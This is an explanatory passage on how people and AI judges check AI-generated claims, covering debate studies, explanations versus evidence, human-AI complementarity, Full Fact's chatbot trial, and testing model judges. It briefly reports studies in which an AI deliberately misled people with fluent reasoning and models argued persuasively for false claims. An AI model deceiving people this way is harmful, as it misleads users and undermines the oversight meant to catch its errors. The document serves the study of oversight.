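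A newer study, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), used stronger debaters but gave them no hidden text to quote. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of questions about little-known scientific and technological subjects. About half the judges started with a false belief. Reading a debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while questioning a single persuader left it at about 50%. The improvement was statistically significant, but 57.6% is only 53 right answers out of 92, which isn't clearly better than the 46 expected from guessing. When the researchers combined several people's verdicts and gave more weight to the confident ones, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%.

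Debate was less reliable for model judges. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. In an earlier study of claims about COVID-19, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), however, model judges that imitated people with particular backgrounds and beliefs reached 78.5% accuracy with debate, compared with 70.1% for human judges.

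Other experiments cast doubt on the assumption that truth is easier to argue for. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), models that argued for false claims persuaded unsure people as well as models that argued for true ones. Falsehoods were less persuasive only to people who already felt confident of the truth. Each person talked with a single model, so an opposing model could still expose the falsehood, and the results suggest that such an opponent is essential. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites another reason for caution, a 2025 comparison of four oversight games. Debate worked best when the gap in ability was the same across games, but all four games succeeded less often as the supervised model grew stronger.

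### Explanations or evidence

An assistant can also give the person a verdict with an explanation, or just find relevant sources. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) compared the two kinds of help in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*. Eighty people on Prolific each judged whether 20 claims were true. Other people had written the claims to be hard to verify. Some participants had no help, some got ten passages from Wikipedia, and some got an explanation that ChatGPT wrote using the same passages.

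| Help | All claims | ChatGPT right | ChatGPT wrong | Time per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59% | 61% | 49% | – |
| Wikipedia passages | 73% | 79% | 54% | 2.5 minutes |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 74% | 87% | 35% | 1.0 minute |

People were almost equally accurate overall with the passages and with the explanations, and they took less than half as long with the explanations. But when an explanation was wrong, people who saw it did worse than those who had no help. The explanations were right 78% of the time, so participants would have scored slightly higher by copying every verdict, as in Pak and colleagues' quiz.

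Si and colleagues also tried showing people an argument for each side, or the explanation together with the passages. Both methods reduced people's reliance on wrong explanations, but neither made people more accurate overall than the passages alone did.

When an AI model is wrong, a fluent explanation can mislead people more than a verdict alone. MIT Media Lab's *Deceptive Reasoning by AI Can Amplify Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) describes an experiment with nearly 600 people in which an AI deliberately misled participants about whether news headlines were true. Their beliefs shifted further towards the falsehood when the AI gave reasons than when it gave only a verdict. The effect was weaker when the reasons had no logical connection to the headline, so people did notice some bad arguments. An honest assistant's mistakes may be less persuasive than these deliberate ones.

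Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind ran a more realistic test in *Human-AI Complementarity*. They used 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers, each labelled by high-quality raters. An AI checker with web search judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly, compared with 80.6% for the majority verdict of ordinary raters. But on the 280 sentences where the checker was least confident, it was right only 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for the raters. Sending those sentences to people and leaving the rest to the checker raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

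The researchers then tried nine ways of helping people with the difficult sentences. Only showing people search results with selected quotations made them significantly more accurate, from about 69% to 73%. This evidence helped when the checker's verdict was right and did no harm when the verdict was wrong. When people also saw the checker's reasoning and verdict, they did better on sentences it had judged correctly but worse on the others, so the overall benefit disappeared.

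When people saw the evidence, the combination of people and checker reached 91.3%. Practice may explain part of that gain, because these ratings came later and people who had already done the task could take part again. In a further round with practised raters, the combination reached 90.3% when the raters had no assistance. Showing them the evidence made no significant difference in that round, and showing them the checker's reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate.

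Dividing the work between people and a model fails if the model's confidence doesn't indicate where people would do better. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, combined more than 420 people with GPT-5-mini on questions about science, facts, long documents and deception. The model alone got 68.9% right, and the combination got 69.3%. People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, and the model was often as confident on those questions as on the rest.

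Xu and colleagues then showed people the model's two most likely answers to the questions where its confidence was lowest, with a short explanation of each. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, compared with 37.7% for the model alone, a difference of less than one question on the 122-question test. People's accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points on questions the model got right and by 5.3 points on those it got wrong. The second increase wasn't statistically significant, so the help clearly made people better at accepting good answers but may not have made them better at rejecting bad ones.

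### Full Fact's trial

People also ask chatbots directly whether something they have seen online is true. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, began routinely testing chatbots' answers to such questions in February 2026. Just before publishing an article about a claim, its reporters put a neutral question about the claim to ChatGPT, Grok and several Gemini models. In the first five months they recorded 39 major errors. Most of the models they asked treated an AI-generated picture of a broken window on a Ryanair plane as real. Grok identified a fire near Glasgow Central Station as an Iranian missile attack on Tel Aviv.

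The count of thirty-nine can't be read as an error rate, and the trial covered claims that were already misleading people. The second stage, in which the reporters asked the same question again after an article appeared, is more informative about how these chatbots check facts. All the models that had been wrong about the Ryanair picture corrected themselves. On a fake picture of Earth from the Artemis II mission, Grok and one Gemini model used Full Fact's articles to correct their answers, but two other Gemini models were still wrong. Grok withdrew a quotation falsely attributed to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, but then claimed that he wasn't the mayor.

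OpenAI and Google objected that Full Fact had used their developer services, which differ from what most people use. OpenAI added that the prompts contained links to social media posts instead of the pictures or videos themselves, and Google said that some of the Gemini models were out of date. Google also said that when it repeated the questions on the Gemini website, the chatbot consistently debunked the claims. Full Fact's articles were presumably online by then, so this test doesn't show how Gemini would have done before anyone had published a check. A chatbot can pass on the conclusion of a careful article it finds, but someone has to investigate a new claim before there is an article to find.

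### Replacing the person with a model

Developers often use a model instead of people to judge answers, as they do when AI labels replace human preferences in training. But a model judge can have biases unrelated to accuracy. Khan and colleagues found that the order of the debaters strongly influenced their judges, which also tended to favour longer arguments. They therefore ran each judgment twice, with the order reversed the second time, and set strict word limits.

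A judge may also give higher scores to text written in its own style. A developer can test for this by having a different model reword answers without changing any facts, then comparing the scores. If a reworded biography of Kvarnholt still includes the false medal but gets a higher score, the change in style raised the score.

Errors are harder to notice when the judge shares them with the model it checks. The judge may have learned from the same web pages as the model, or may find the same pages when it searches. If both rely on the obituary that wrongly reported that Kvarnholt received the medal, the judge will confirm the claim.

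Suppose a model writes 1,000 claims, 100 of them wrong, and someone corrects every claim that a checker flags. An independent checker misses 20% of the errors, while one that shares the model's sources misses 70%. For simplicity, neither flags any true claims.

| Checker | Errors flagged | Errors left | Share of claims still wrong | Verdicts that match the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0 | 100 | 10% | 90% |
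| Shares the model's sources | 30 | 70 | 7% | 93% |
| Independent | 80 | 20 | 2% | 98% |

Accuracy is a misleading measure of the weaker checker, which shares the model's sources. Its verdicts are 93% accurate because most claims were true to begin with. A developer who used it to estimate the model's error rate would get 3% instead of 10%.

Adding more checkers helps only to the extent that they miss different errors. If another independent checker misses 20% of the 20 errors left in the last row, four remain. But 63 of the 70 errors in the row above remain if the added checker uses the same sources as the others and misses 90% of them.

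Real models' errors do overlap. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often chose the same wrong answer to multiple-choice questions, especially if they were accurate or came from the same developer. Using a judge from another company may therefore help, but *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that judges' errors were about as correlated across providers as within one. The results may differ because the second study had models judge which answer people prefer. Of the combinations it tested, a mix of leading commercial models and open models gave the most independent verdicts.

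A different kind of judge may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with a cheaper, faster type of judge and found that the two agreed with each other more than with the human labels. Some of their shared "errors" may be cases where the human raters disagreed among themselves, which would make the labels uncertain.

Discussing their verdicts can make AI judges less accurate. Carro and colleagues gave three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 different beliefs about a subject, had them read a debate and required them to agree on a verdict. Accuracy fell from 49% to 44% during the discussion, because judges tended to join the majority whether or not it was right. Seven copies did no better than three when they discussed without having to agree. However, discussion raised the accuracy of panels of seven that mixed different models from 58% to 64%.

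### Testing a judge before relying on it

A team can find out how many errors a judge misses by comparing its verdicts with experts' verdicts. The test claims should come from the model that the judge will check and cover the same subjects. A judge may catch most of one model's errors but miss many made by a model that shares its sources. At least two experts should label the claims separately, with access to good evidence and without seeing the judge's verdicts. The team should record how often the experts disagree, and either settle each disputed label or leave the claim out.

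The team then needs to know the share of false claims that the judge accepted and the share of true claims that it rejected. Overall agreement isn't enough, since the checker in the example that accepted everything agreed with the truth 90% of the time. The harm from each kind of mistake depends on what happens next. If a person reviews every rejected claim, rejecting a true claim wastes that person's time, but nobody reviews a false claim that the judge accepted.

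The test also has to contain enough errors. If 10% of claims are wrong, experts have to label about 500 claims to find 50 errors. If the judge misses ten of those errors, its measured miss rate is 20%, but the true rate could plausibly be between 11% and 33%. With 2,000 claims and 200 errors, the same measured rate would narrow the range to about 15–26%. The team can add errors deliberately, as McAleese and colleagues' contractors did, but should report the results for these separately because they may be easier or harder to catch than the model's own errors.

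If the judge gives a confidence score, the team can use the same labels to check whether the score is useful. They can group the claims by confidence and compare the judge's accuracy in each group with that of the people who would otherwise check them. Passing a group to people makes sense only if they do better than the judge on it, as they did in Jain and colleagues' study but not on the questions GPT-5-mini was least sure about. The team should repeat the test when it changes the model, the judge or the search tool, and as its raters gain experience.
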